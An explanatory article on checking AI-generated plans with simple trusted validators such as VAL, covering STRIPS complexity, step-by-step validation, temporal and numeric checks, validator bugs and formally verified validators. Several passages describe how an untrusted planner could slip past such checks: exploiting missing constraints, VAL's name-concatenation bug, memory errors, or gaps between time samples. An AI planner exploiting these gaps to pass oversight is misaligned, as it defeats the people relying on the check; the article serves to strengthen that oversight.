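# Checking AI-generated plans with an independent, trusted validator

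## Why a weak checker might oversee a strong planner

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is any person or program that proposes a plan, which is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches, to be carried out later. Planners make mistakes. A planner may also be so much better at planning than the people relying on it that they cannot tell, by reading a plan of several hundred steps, whether it works or what else it does. An old remedy is to pass the finished plan to a validator, a separate and much simpler program that works through the plan and accepts or rejects it without searching for one of its own. Plan validation is interesting for the oversight of AI systems because people with good grounds to trust the validator might not need to trust the planner.

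A validator checks a plan against a domain model. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives a household robot nine basic actions, including navigating to an object, grasping it, opening and closing containers, and switching appliances on and off. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, the facts it changes. To grasp a potato that is in the fridge, the robot must be near it and the fridge must be open; afterwards the robot is holding the potato. The domain model consists of the possible facts and the preconditions and effects of every action. Somebody wrote this model, and it is the only information the validator has about kitchens.

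The specification consists of a goal (the potato is on the counter) and constraints, which are formal conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. Wang and colleagues require the robot to close any container it has opened and to switch off any safety-critical appliance it has switched on. A plan that puts the potato on the counter but leaves the fridge open fails because it violates a constraint, even though it reaches the goal. Researchers usually write the specification in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the kinds of object and the actions, and a task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

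A runtime monitor, unlike a validator, checks each action just before the robot carries it out, and can block it. The monitor can use fresh sensor readings, which a validator working in advance does not have. But the validator has the whole plan, so it can reject the plan before the robot starts because of a problem at step 200.

### What finding costs and what checking costs

A weak checker might be able to oversee a strong planner because checking a plan takes less computation than finding one. This difference is easiest to state for STRIPS, a planning language that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson devised in 1971 and that later inspired PDDL. In the simplest form of STRIPS, a state is a list of the facts that are true, and any fact not on the list is false. An action specifies which facts must be true or false beforehand and which facts it makes true or false.

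*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) illustrates STRIPS with three blocks. Block C sits on A, while A and B sit on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Anyone who takes the two goals one at a time may get stuck, because B can't move onto C while A is on B. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Checking this plan takes no insight, because the checker only has to keep a list of the facts that are currently true. The first move requires that C is on A and that nothing is on C, and both facts are on the list. The checker then deletes "C is on A", adds "C is on the table" and "nothing is on A", and goes to the next move. After the third move, it checks that the two goal facts are on the list.

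With *n* possible facts, checking each step takes at most some fixed multiple of *n* operations, since an action cannot have more than *n* preconditions. Checking a plan of *L* steps therefore takes at most on the order of *n* × *L* operations. The checker only has to look up the actions in the plan, whereas the planner has to choose repeatedly among all the possible ones. In Bylander's encoding, *b* blocks allow *b*³ − *b*² different moves, which is 18 for three blocks and more than 100 million for 477.

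Finding a plan is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, which Bylander proved is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS tasks. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, because every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time.

Bylander's proof has two parts. The first shows that planning is in PSPACE. With *n* facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps; a longer plan would visit some state twice, and the steps between the two visits could be removed. A program can look for such a plan by trying every state as a possible midpoint, then searching each half in the same way, and so on. It has to store only about one midpoint for each of roughly *n* levels, although its running time is astronomical.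 The second part shows that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE by turning a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with a limited tape into a planning task. Facts record the symbol in each cell of the tape, the position of the reading head and the machine's internal state. Three actions carry out each step of the computation, and the goal is the single fact "accept", so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

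### Long plans and unproved conjectures

Checking a plan is fast relative to its length, but some tasks have only extremely long plans. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, describe a binary counter with one action per bit. Each action switches its bit on and all lower bits off, and is possible only when its bit is off and all lower bits are on. Counting from 0 to 16 with five bits takes 16 actions, and each additional bit doubles the number needed to switch on the highest bit. With sixty bits, that takes 2⁵⁹ actions. A checker that simulated a billion actions per second would need about 18 years, although the task's description fits on a few pages. Finding the plan is easy because only one action is possible at each step. Bäckström and Jonsson also show that some long plans probably have no compact form from which one can efficiently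 read off the actions.

This is less damaging for oversight than it looks, because a planner that submits an explicit list has to write out every step, and somebody then has to carry out every step, so plans of 2⁵⁹ actions will not come up for approval. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer can verify a plan of polynomial length in polynomial time. If every solvable task of some kind has such a plan, planning for that kind of task is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found.

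The P versus NP question is whether solutions that are quick to check can still be slow to find. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The question was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity. His example is a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all. Bylander noted in 1994 that even the wider gap between P and PSPACE was unproven.

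Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He adds that even if they differ, existing solvers could do well on the problems people care about. The same caution applies to Bylander's theorem, which concerns the worst case and is weak evidence of how hard any particular delivery schedule is.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic problem of satisfying logical formulas, needs time exponential in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) describes a refutation that OpenAI published in October 2026. Easier search does not make checking less sound, because a validator's verdict depends on the plan and the specification, not on how hard the plan was to find. The refutation also has not made search easier in practice. According to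 Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in the memory of any computer.

Oversight depends only on the proven result that checking a plan takes little computation. The claim that finding a plan is hard is partly conjecture. If finding plans also came to take little computation, people could run a simple planner of their own and would have less reason to consult a powerful one they do not trust, and the checker would work as well as before.

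### The strong planner

For years researchers reported that language models could not plan reliably, so how to oversee a strong general-purpose planner was a somewhat hypothetical question. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested whether that had changed. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block stacking, elevator control and package transport. Because the tasks were new, the answers could not have been in the models' training data. The block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some of their plans ran past 1,000 steps, whereas an earlier, widely used test had stopped at 5 blocks and 16 steps.

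Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The classical planners, which are search programs built for planning, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. A model's answer counted only if VAL, a validator for PDDL plans, accepted it. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated all the tests with the names of actions, facts and objects replaced by random strings. This makes no difference to a search program, but it removes any hint to a language model of what the symbols mean.

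| System | Type | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | language model | 20 | 0 |

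A lead of 11 tasks is small, given only one attempt at each task. It is also uneven across domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but it solved only 16 of the tasks about planetary rovers, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. The results with random names are more informative. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped it there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with the original names.

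Several of the accepted plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for an elevator task. Checking a plan that long by eye would be tedious, but a simulator can do it easily. A language model doesn't guarantee that its plans are valid, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks. The validator, VAL, determined which plans were valid.

Scorpion Maidu does almost as well as the untrusted planner on a single processor core and uses a tiny fraction of the energy, which weakens the case for using an untrusted planner at all. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that the models need far more computation, but see their advantage in handling ordinary language, incomplete specifications and new domains without engineering effort. That advantage is real, but incomplete specifications also make oversight harder because they give a validator less to check against.

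Newer results for smaller models are more mixed. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that Qwen3-8B succeeded on 41.2% of single household tasks and 19.9% of instructions that combined several tasks. When a program with an explicit domain model reviewed its plans, these figures rose to 91.8% and 92.6%. The gain does not come from checking alone, because the program repairs some mistakes itself, such as a forgotten walk to the fridge, and returns others to the language model. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports that larger versions of smaller open models are better at judging whether an action applies and what it changes, but hardly any better at judging whether a goal is reachable. The study tested no frontier models, so it does not contradict the competition results, but it suggests that planning involves several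 skills that improve at different rates.

### Four assumptions

Suppose that a validator accepts a plan from a planner nobody trusts. To conclude that the plan is safe to carry out, one has to assume four things:

1. The checker is sound, meaning that every plan it accepts does satisfy the specification in the domain model.
2. The constraints say what the people who wrote them meant.
3. The domain model fits the world, so that the real actions do what the model predicts.
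4. The actions that the robot or computer system carries out are the ones that the validator checked.

The claim to test is that if all four conditions hold, the planner's abilities and motives no longer matter. If the checker is sound, it is sound however capable the planner is. But a missing constraint or a wrong entry in the domain model is more dangerous when the planner is better. A strong planner considers many more plans than a weak one, so it is more likely to find one that gets to the potato by sweeping the eggs onto the floor. It may choose that plan if it is shorter, and the validator will accept it if no constraint mentions eggs.

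## How a validator checks a plan, step by step

A classical plan is a list of actions that happen one after another, take no time and have predictable effects. A validator checks such a plan by simulating it from the initial state in the task file:

1. Look up the next action in the domain model. Reject the plan if the model has no action of that name, or if the plan gives it the wrong number or kind of objects.
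2. Test the action's precondition in the current state. Reject the plan if the precondition is false.
3. Delete from the state the facts that the action makes false, then add the facts that it makes true.
4. Repeat until no actions remain.
5. Test the goal in the final state. Accept the plan if the goal is true, and reject it otherwise.

In symbols, the update is s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add, where s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and Del and Add are the facts that the action deletes and adds. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) uses this rule to define a valid plan. PDDL2.1 is the version of PDDL that introduced actions with durations.

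The simulation relies on the closed-world assumption, the STRIPS rule that any fact missing from the state counts as false. The validator therefore never has to handle unknown values. But if somebody forgets to enter a fact, the validator treats it as false.

### A hospital robot

Suppose a robot has to take a drug from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. The pharmacy opens onto a corridor, and a locked door separates the corridor from the ward. The objects are the robot, the drug, three rooms (pharmacy, corridor and ward) and two doors (pharmacy-door and ward-door). The domain model describes them with four predicates, which are templates for facts:

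- at(x, room): the robot or the drug is in the room.
- holding(drug): the robot is holding the drug.
- locked(door): the door is locked.
- beside(door, room): the door opens into the room.

There are five actions:

| Action | Precondition | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(drug, room) | at(robot, room), at(drug, room) | at(drug, room) | holding(drug) |
| put-down(drug, room) | at(robot, room), holding(drug) | holding(drug) | at(drug, room) |
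| unlock(door, room) | at(robot, room), beside(door, room), locked(door) | locked(door) | nothing |
| lock(door, room) | at(robot, room), beside(door, room), not locked(door) | nothing | locked(door) |
| move(room1, room2, door) | at(robot, room1), beside(door, room1), beside(door, room2), not locked(door) | at(robot, room1) | at(robot, room2) |

The goal is at(drug, ward). The initial state has seven facts. Four of them never change: pharmacy-door is beside the pharmacy and the corridor, and ward-door is beside the corridor and the ward. The table below omits those four and shows the rest of the state as the validator works through a valid plan.

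| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (initial state) | at(robot, pharmacy), at(drug, pharmacy), locked(ward-door) |
| 1 | pick-up(drug, pharmacy) | at(robot, pharmacy), holding(drug), locked(ward-door) |
| 2 | move(pharmacy, corridor, pharmacy-door) | at(robot, corridor), holding(drug), locked(ward-door) |
| 3 | unlock(ward-door, corridor) | at(robot, corridor), holding(drug) |
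| 4 | move(corridor, ward, ward-door) | at(robot, ward), holding(drug) |
| 5 | put-down(drug, ward) | at(robot, ward), at(drug, ward) |

Step 2 depends on the closed-world assumption. The robot can pass through pharmacy-door only if the door is unlocked, and the validator treats it as unlocked because locked(pharmacy-door) is not on the list. If the real door were locked and nobody had entered that fact, the validator would still accept the plan.

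The plan also leaves the ward door unlocked. It is still valid, because the goal concerns only the drug. A sixth action, lock(ward-door, ward), would relock the door, but this specification doesn't require it.

Deleting before adding matters in odd cases where an action deletes and adds the same fact. For example, the domain model allows the pointless action move(corridor, corridor, pharmacy-door), which deletes and adds at(robot, corridor). Deleting first leaves the robot in the corridor, while adding first would leave it in no room.

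Now suppose the planner leaves out the unlocking. The third step is then move(corridor, ward, ward-door), and the state after step 2 still contains locked(ward-door). The validator rejects the plan with a message such as this:

```
Plan invalid.
Step 3, move(corridor, ward, ward-door): precondition not satisfied.
Set locked(ward-door) to false.
```

The last line follows the form of the advice given by VAL, the validator that Corrêa and colleagues later used to judge language models' plans. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) added this advice in *VAL*. Without any options, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A more detailed setting names the action that failed, and the advice lists the conditions that were false, in this case one of four. If a precondition can be met in more than one way, the advice lists the alternatives and states that at least one is needed. It does not name an action that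 would help, so the planner still has to find one, in this case unlocking the door.

Under Fox and Long's definitions, an action whose precondition is false has no result. The validator then has no state in which to test the next step, so a single run may reveal only the first of several mistakes.

A plan can also fail when every step can be carried out. If the planner leaves out only the final put-down, the robot ends up in the ward still holding the drug. The drug is physically in the ward, but at(drug, ward) is not on the list, because pick-up deletes the drug's location and only put-down adds a new one. Fox and Long call such a plan executable but not valid.

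### Where VAL came from

Drew McDermott and the committee of the first International Planning Competition proposed PDDL as a common language in 1998. McDermott wrote a simple validator for it, which accepted only plans with one action at a time. Fox and Long organised the third competition, held in 2002, and extended the language with durations and a new treatment of numbers. *Validating plans with continuous effects* (Howey and Long, 2003) reports that the entrants' programs produced more than 5,000 plans. That was far too many to judge by hand, so VAL was used to judge them.

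VAL also settled arguments about what the language meant. Fox and Long needed 20 formal definitions to say what a valid plan was. Few people read such definitions closely, but entrants could run a plan through VAL and see the verdict. Howey and colleagues point out that this was useful even for planners proven sound, because the proof relies on the developer's own reading of the language. A shared validator applies the same reading to every planner, so a mistake in it affects everybody's results.

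### Actions that take time

In PDDL2.1 an action can have a duration, and each of its conditions applies at the start, at the end or throughout. Suppose moving from the corridor to the ward takes 20 seconds. The robot must be in the corridor at the start, and the door must be unlocked at the start and throughout. The robot leaves the corridor at the start and is in the ward at the end.

Fox and Long reduce this to the classical case by replacing the long action with two instantaneous ones, for its start and its end, and adding tests for the conditions that must hold throughout. Each test falls halfway between two consecutive moments when something in the plan happens. Suppose the robot moves from second 10 to second 30, and the plan also has the building's control system lock the ward door at second 20. The validator tests whether the door is unlocked at seconds 15 and 25, and the second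 test fails. One test per gap is enough here because facts can change only at the moments listed in the plan.

Simultaneous actions need a further rule. Under Fox and Long's rule of "no moving targets", one action may not depend on a fact at the instant another action changes it. If the robot finishes unlocking the door at second 10, a move that needs the door unlocked cannot also start at second 10. The planner has to leave a small gap between the two, so with a minimum separation of 0.01 seconds, the robot can start moving at second 10.01.

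McDermott and others preferred to let such actions happen in sequence at the same instant. Howey and Long find this hard to justify, because it is unclear how a real machine could guarantee the order. The stricter rule also takes little computation to check, since the validator only has to compare what the actions use and change. It rejects some harmless plans, but for oversight that is the right direction in which to err. Suppose the robot may enter if it has a pass or the door is unlocked, and somebody locks the door at the instant the robot sets off. A robot with a pass would get through either way, but the validator still rejects the plan.

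### Numbers and tolerance

A PDDL2.1 state can include numbers, such as the charge in the robot's battery. Actions can test, set, increase or decrease these numbers, and the validator updates them along with the facts. Some values can't be written exactly in a plan. Fox and Long imagine a task that requires an action at exactly time √2. A planner has to write the time with finitely many digits, perhaps as 1.41, and strictly speaking that plan is wrong. VAL therefore tests numeric conditions to within a tolerance, and this plan passes if the tolerance is 0.01.

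A validator that uses a tolerance can also accept a plan that exceeds a limit by 0.005. Fox and Long think this rarely matters, because the domain model is itself only an approximation of the world. That seems reasonable for fuel levels if whoever sets the limit leaves a margin larger than the tolerance. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) describes an alternative, a validator that computes with exact fractions and needs neither a tolerance nor a fixed minimum gap. It agreed with VAL on every test plan and was slower, but never took more than a second. It handles actions with durations but not changing quantities such as fuel, which cause much of the trouble with precision.

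### When a curve crosses a line

A quantity that changes continuously can break a limit and recover between two moments listed in the plan. Howey and Long give the example of a generator that has to run for 100 units of time and burns one unit of fuel in each. The generator holds 60 units of fuel and starts full. Two spare tanks hold 25 units each, and fuel drains from them quickly at first, then more slowly as they empty.

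One plan starts the generator at time 1 and begins emptying the first spare tank into it at time 6. Emptying the tank takes 25 time units. After *t* time units of refuelling, the generator holds 55 + *t* − 0.04*t*² units of fuel. This is 55 at both the start and the end of refuelling, below the generator's capacity of 60, so a validator that tested only those two times would accept the plan. But at *t* = 12.5 the formula gives 61.25, so the generator has already overflowed. Testing the midpoint as well would catch this overflow, but it could miss others that peak at a different time.

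VAL instead works out when the level reaches the limit. Setting the formula equal to 60 gives *t* = 6.91 and *t* = 18.09, and the generator is over capacity between those times. The earliest valid start for refuelling is time 7.25, which makes the level peak at exactly 60. A cruder model that treats all 25 units as arriving at once would be easier to check and would never miss an overflow, but it would rule out refuelling before time 26 and so reject many plans that work.

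VAL has to find every crossing, because missing one could mean accepting a bad plan. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, refuse to trade accuracy for speed here. For polynomials, VAL's method builds on Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes. The generator's equation can be rearranged as 0.04*t*² − *t* + 5 = 0. Its signs change twice, so there cannot be a third crossing.

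Curves are polynomials if their rates of change come from simple arithmetic and no quantity's rate depends, even indirectly, on the quantity itself. VAL also handles some exponential curves by approximation. Howey and Long know of no numerical method that is infallible for every system of equations PDDL2.1 can express, so the validator has to limit what a domain model may contain.

### Planning for a Mars lander

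In *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, Howey, Long and Fox (2005) applied the work on continuous change by using VAL to check plans for Beagle 2, a lander that was due to reach Mars on 25 December 2003 but failed. The European Space Agency funded the project, which studied how automated tools could help human planners if the mission were repeated. The domain model grew to nearly 70 actions. Battery charge mattered most, because the lander ran on solar power with little to spare.

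In one trial, a person sketched a plan to photograph a rock called "peanuts" and examine it under a microscope. VAL rejected the plan because the microscope was neither in position nor in focus. Adding the missing steps created a new conflict, because the arm would move while its camera was taking a picture. VAL accepted the plan after some rescheduling.

Howey and colleagues then checked the same plan with a nearly empty battery in the initial state. VAL rejected the plan because early in the morning the instruments would draw more power than the solar panels supplied, and the charge would dip below the safe minimum. The short message showed only that a condition of the action "generate-solar-power", which began at time 1, was not satisfied. A person had to read the graph in VAL's full report to see when and why the charge dipped.

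### Events that the plan does not list

In PDDL2.1, nearly everything that happens is an action in the plan. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) describes PDDL+, which adds processes, such as a battery charging in sunlight, and events, such as a bath overflowing. The domain model defines when these occur, but the plan does not list them, so the validator has to work them out.

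*Validating Plans with Exogenous Events* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) explains how VAL handles events. Between one action and the next, VAL finds the earliest time at which the condition for some event becomes true. It checks all limits up to that time, updates the numbers and applies the event. It then searches the rest of the interval again, because the event may have changed how fast the numbers are rising or falling. An event can occur again only if its condition has been false in the meantime.

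The number of possible events can be large. If any lit match can blow up any kitchen with a gas leak, then 5 kitchens and 362 matches make 1,810 possible explosions. VAL tests only events that involve something that has just changed, so lighting one match leaves five explosions to test, one for each kitchen. A curve that only touches a threshold may or may not trigger an event, depending on whether the modeller wrote "less than" or "at most", and rounding errors can hide that difference.

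Events also mean that PDDL+ plans, unlike classical plans, are not always easy to check. Fox and Long show that a chain of PDDL+ events can carry out any computer program, one instruction per event. If a plan's only action starts the program and the goal is for the program to have halted, the plan is valid exactly when the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program will stop.

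Fox and Long reply that realistic models don't need such chains, and that sensible restrictions make checking efficient again. VAL does not enforce all of these restrictions. A bouncing ball can hit the floor infinitely often in a finite time, each bounce shorter than the last, and Howey and colleagues admit that VAL may fail unpredictably or never finish on such a plan. They consider this unimportant because a person would notice. It matters more if the planner is untrusted. Although the planner doesn't write the events, it chooses the actions that trigger them, so the validator needs a time limit and must reject any plan it can't finish checking in time.

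### PPS and the gaps between samples

*PPS* (Scala, Percassi and Vallati, 2026) presents a simulator that handles PDDL+ more simply, by advancing the clock in fixed steps. PPS takes a domain file, a task file, a plan and a step length δ, which defaults to 1. It computes the state at multiples of δ, applying processes, events and the plan's actions. The plan must include an end time, because processes may still be running after the last action. PPS stops at the first action whose precondition is false, lists the goals not yet reached and estimates how far away they are. It can also print the state at every step, which helps people find mistakes in the domain model.

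Percassi, Scala and Vallati (2022), in *The Power of Reformulation*, had earlier used a different method. They translated the plan and its task into a new planning task that has a solution only if the plan is valid, then gave the new task to a planner. This reuses existing software, but the verdict then depends on a planner, and a validator is supposed to remove the need to trust such a complicated program.

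Fixed steps avoid the search for crossings, but they change what "valid" means. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (2026) gives the formal definition, in which all times in the plan must be multiples of the step length δ. A plan that lasts 22 time units therefore has 22 steps if δ is 1. Each process applies its change for a step all at once, which introduces an error when the value follows a curve. If the simulation used steps of 0.25 and held rates constant during each step, the generator that starts refuelling at time 7.25 would peak at 60.125 units instead of 60, and the simulation would reject a plan that is valid in continuous time.

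The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the hospital robot rolls down the corridor at one metre per second, and a swinging door will hit it if it is between 2.3 and 2.7 metres from the pharmacy. With steps of one second, the simulation places the robot at 2 metres and then at 3 metres. Neither position is in the danger zone, so the collision event does not occur and the plan passes. With δ at 0.1, the simulation would catch the collision but would need ten times as many steps. Users of PPS can rerun a plan with a smaller δ, but the right value depends on the narrowest danger in the model. At δ = 0.01, the robot still advances a centimetre per step, so the simulation could miss a light beam a few millimetres wide.

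## How far the checker itself can be trusted

A validator can also be wrong about plans that involve no continuous change, because its code can have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found bugs in both VAL and INVAL, a validator that Patrik Haslum wrote in Common Lisp.

### Bugs in VAL and INVAL

The most serious bug makes VAL confuse two different facts. Suppose an action requires P(OA, OB), but the state contains only P(O, AOB), where P is a predicate and O, OA, OB and AOB are objects. VAL should reject the plan because the two facts concern different objects, but it treats the precondition as satisfied. VAL probably joins the names in each fact before comparing them, which would turn both facts into POAOB. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this bug to construct wrong plans that VAL accepted.

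The hospital robot could run into the same problem if there were drugs called drug and drugb, and rooms called ward and bward. The facts at(drug, bward) and at(drugb, ward) are identical once the spaces and punctuation are removed. If drugb is in ward, VAL might accept a plan in which the robot picks up drug in bward, even though drug isn't there.

The bug did not show up when Abdulaziz and Lammich ran the validators on plans for 27 domains from past planning competitions. One likely reason is that only certain combinations of names trigger it. Benchmark objects tend to have names like spanner1 and location2, and spanner1location2 splits into two such names in only one way. The plans were also a poor test because they came from Fast Downward, a well-established planner whose plans are normally valid. A validator that wrongly accepts some invalid plans still correctly accepts every valid one.

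*PastaLean* (2026), which describes a tool for translating Python programs into the proof language Lean, points out that a validator that accepted everything would pass every test of this kind. A useful test corrupts a valid input and checks that the validator rejects it. For plans, that means deleting or altering a step. Such a test would still have missed the confusion in VAL unless someone had also thought to try strange names.

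The competition plans did expose a different problem. VAL crashed on 111 of them with a segmentation fault, which happens when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to use. INVAL accepted 1,374 plans and VAL accepted 1,263, a difference of 111. VAL also sometimes rejects a valid plan that includes an action with no preconditions. INVAL never finishes if its type-checker is on and the domain's types form a circle, such as when every nurse is a kind of employee and every employee is a kind of nurse.

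A validator that crashes or never finishes does little harm to oversight if the surrounding system treats a missing verdict as a rejection. Segmentation faults are still worrying when the planner is untrusted, because attackers often exploit memory errors to take control of a program. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported all the bugs to the two projects.

### A validator with a proof

VAL is written in C++ and has many optimisations that make it fast but hard to compare with the definition of a valid plan. INVAL follows the definition more closely but is much slower. Abdulaziz and Lammich avoided this trade-off by writing the definition and the program separately and then proving that they agree. They used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, in which a small core program called the kernel checks every step of a mathematical proof. A bug elsewhere in Isabelle can make a correct proof fail, but it cannot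 make the kernel accept a false theorem.

The definition can use mathematical ideas that a computer cannot run directly. For example, under the definition, an object fits an action if the object's type can be reached from the required type through any number of subtype links. The program checks this with an ordinary graph search, and a proof shows that the search always gives the same result as the definition. The program also replaces abstract sets with balanced trees, which are quick to search, and combines testing an action's precondition with applying its effects.

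The final theorem states that, for every task and every plan, the program reports success exactly when the task is well formed and the plan is valid under the definition. The program is therefore sound and complete, since it accepts every valid plan for a well-formed task and no others. Unlike a test, the theorem also covers tasks with strange names. Isabelle then generates a runnable Standard ML program from the functions in the proof.

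People still have to read the definition and decide whether it is right, so it helps that the definition is short. Abdulaziz and Lammich counted the lines that each validator uses for the same ideas:

| What the lines define | VAL | INVAL | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying an action | 75 | 23 | 3 |
| Whether an action can be applied | 67 | 69 | 15 |
| Whether an action is well formed | 87 | 77 | 25 |
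| Whether a plan is valid | 224 | 163 | 50 |

The counts are only a rough guide, because the validators support different features. Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved some theorems as sanity checks on the definition. One shows that carrying out a well-typed plan never produces a state with undeclared objects or predicates. A mistake in the definition would probably have made some of these theorems impossible to prove.

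Software that has been proved correct is often very slow. Abdulaziz and Lammich mention one such program, which checks models of software and takes about 400 times as long as its unverified counterpart. Their validator does much better, never needing more than 0.12 seconds in 24 of the 27 domains. Its slowest plan, in a transport domain called nomystery, took 5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for INVAL's slowest. VAL needed at most 0.6 seconds there, but accepted only 37 of the 50 plans.

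The validator for plans with durations, from *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, builds on this work. Fox and Long's official definition of a valid temporal plan describes an algorithm, including the tests halfway between events. The newer definition requires a running action's conditions to hold throughout, and an Isabelle proof shows that the two definitions agree. The test can fall anywhere in each gap without changing the result. VAL can also reject a good plan if someone sets its minimum gap between actions too large, which cannot happen with the newer validator. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends verified checking to evidence that a temporal task has no plan.

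### The trusted base

A proof makes the trusted base smaller but does not get rid of it. The trusted base is everything that must be right for an acceptance to mean what it says. For Abdulaziz and Lammich's validator, it includes:

- the parser, which turns the text of the PDDL files into data for the proved program
- the command-line interface, which passes the files on and displays the verdict
- the definition of a valid plan, which has to match what people mean by one
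- Isabelle's kernel and its code generator
- the Standard ML compiler, the operating system and the hardware

Abdulaziz and Lammich have no proof that their parser is correct. If it dropped the word "not" from a precondition, the proved program would correctly check the plan against the wrong task. The temporal validator's parser is also unproved, although its developers built it from small standard pieces so that people can check it by reading the code.

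The definition is hard to get right because people disagree about what parts of PDDL mean. For example, the language lets a modeller declare that a type belongs to "either" of two larger types, and validators interpret this differently. Abdulaziz and Lammich left the feature out. They also said that disagreement about actions with durations was an obstacle to extending their work.

The domain model and the constraints are also part of the trusted base. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) illustrates where proof helps and where it doesn't. Researchers built formal models of a game, planted errors, and compared how well two methods caught them. One was an ordinary Python program, and the other combined Lean, a theorem prover like Isabelle, with a separate audit of the theorems. Both rejected all 12 invalid certificates (evidence offered for a conclusion). Only the Lean method caught three mismatches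 between the Python and Lean versions of the model and three bounds that had the wrong direction.

The audit flagged six theorems that were true for a useless reason, such as an assumption that nothing could satisfy. For example, any theorem about all three-armed robots is true, but useless, if no robot has three arms. Neither method detected errors in the model's rules or theorems about the wrong goal. A better proof checker would not have found them either, because these errors don't make the proof invalid.

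Readers can also mistake a theorem about one part of a validator for a guarantee about the whole. The validator in *PastaLean* makes four checks on the evidence about a program's types, including whether the evidence belongs to the right program and whether the stated types match those in the source code. The theorems about this validator cover only the check that recomputes each verdict. *PastaLean* warns against reading them as covering the comparison with the source code.

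None of this requires trusting whoever writes the proof. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, to write programs that solve every task in a domain, along with proofs that they do. In one domain, a man walks down a one-way path to a gate, where he has to tighten loose nuts with spanners that each work only once. The solution is to pick up every spanner on the way. The model succeeded in 12 of 13 domains, and Lean's kernel checked the proofs.

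Earlier programs of this kind had solved every test task, but only a person could judge whether they would solve all the others. Stein and colleagues do not have to trust GPT-5.6 Sol, but they still have to trust Lean's kernel, their own conversion from PDDL to Lean, and the conditions they wrote defining which tasks count. *LeanPlan* (2026) instead proves theorems about the planner itself, which guarantee that any plan it returns reaches the goal. A separate validator would then mainly guard against mistakes in the parts outside the proof.

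### Language models as checkers

Language models can check plans written in ordinary English, for which nobody has a domain model, but early results were poor. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), GPT-4 judged 100 of its own block-stacking plans, and VAL supplied the correct verdicts. GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

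Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran a larger set of tests on GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. "Mystery" block stacking is ordinary block stacking with misleading names for the actions and facts. In the Game of 24, the player must write an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers and equals 24.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
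|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery block stacking | 0.5% | 97.1% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |

The 0.5% is unimpressive because GPT-4 rejected nearly everything in that test. Letting GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers raised its success on block stacking from 40% to 55%, but lowered it on graph colouring from 16% to 2%. Simply asking GPT-4 again until VAL accepted a plan, up to 15 times, gave 68% success on block stacking.

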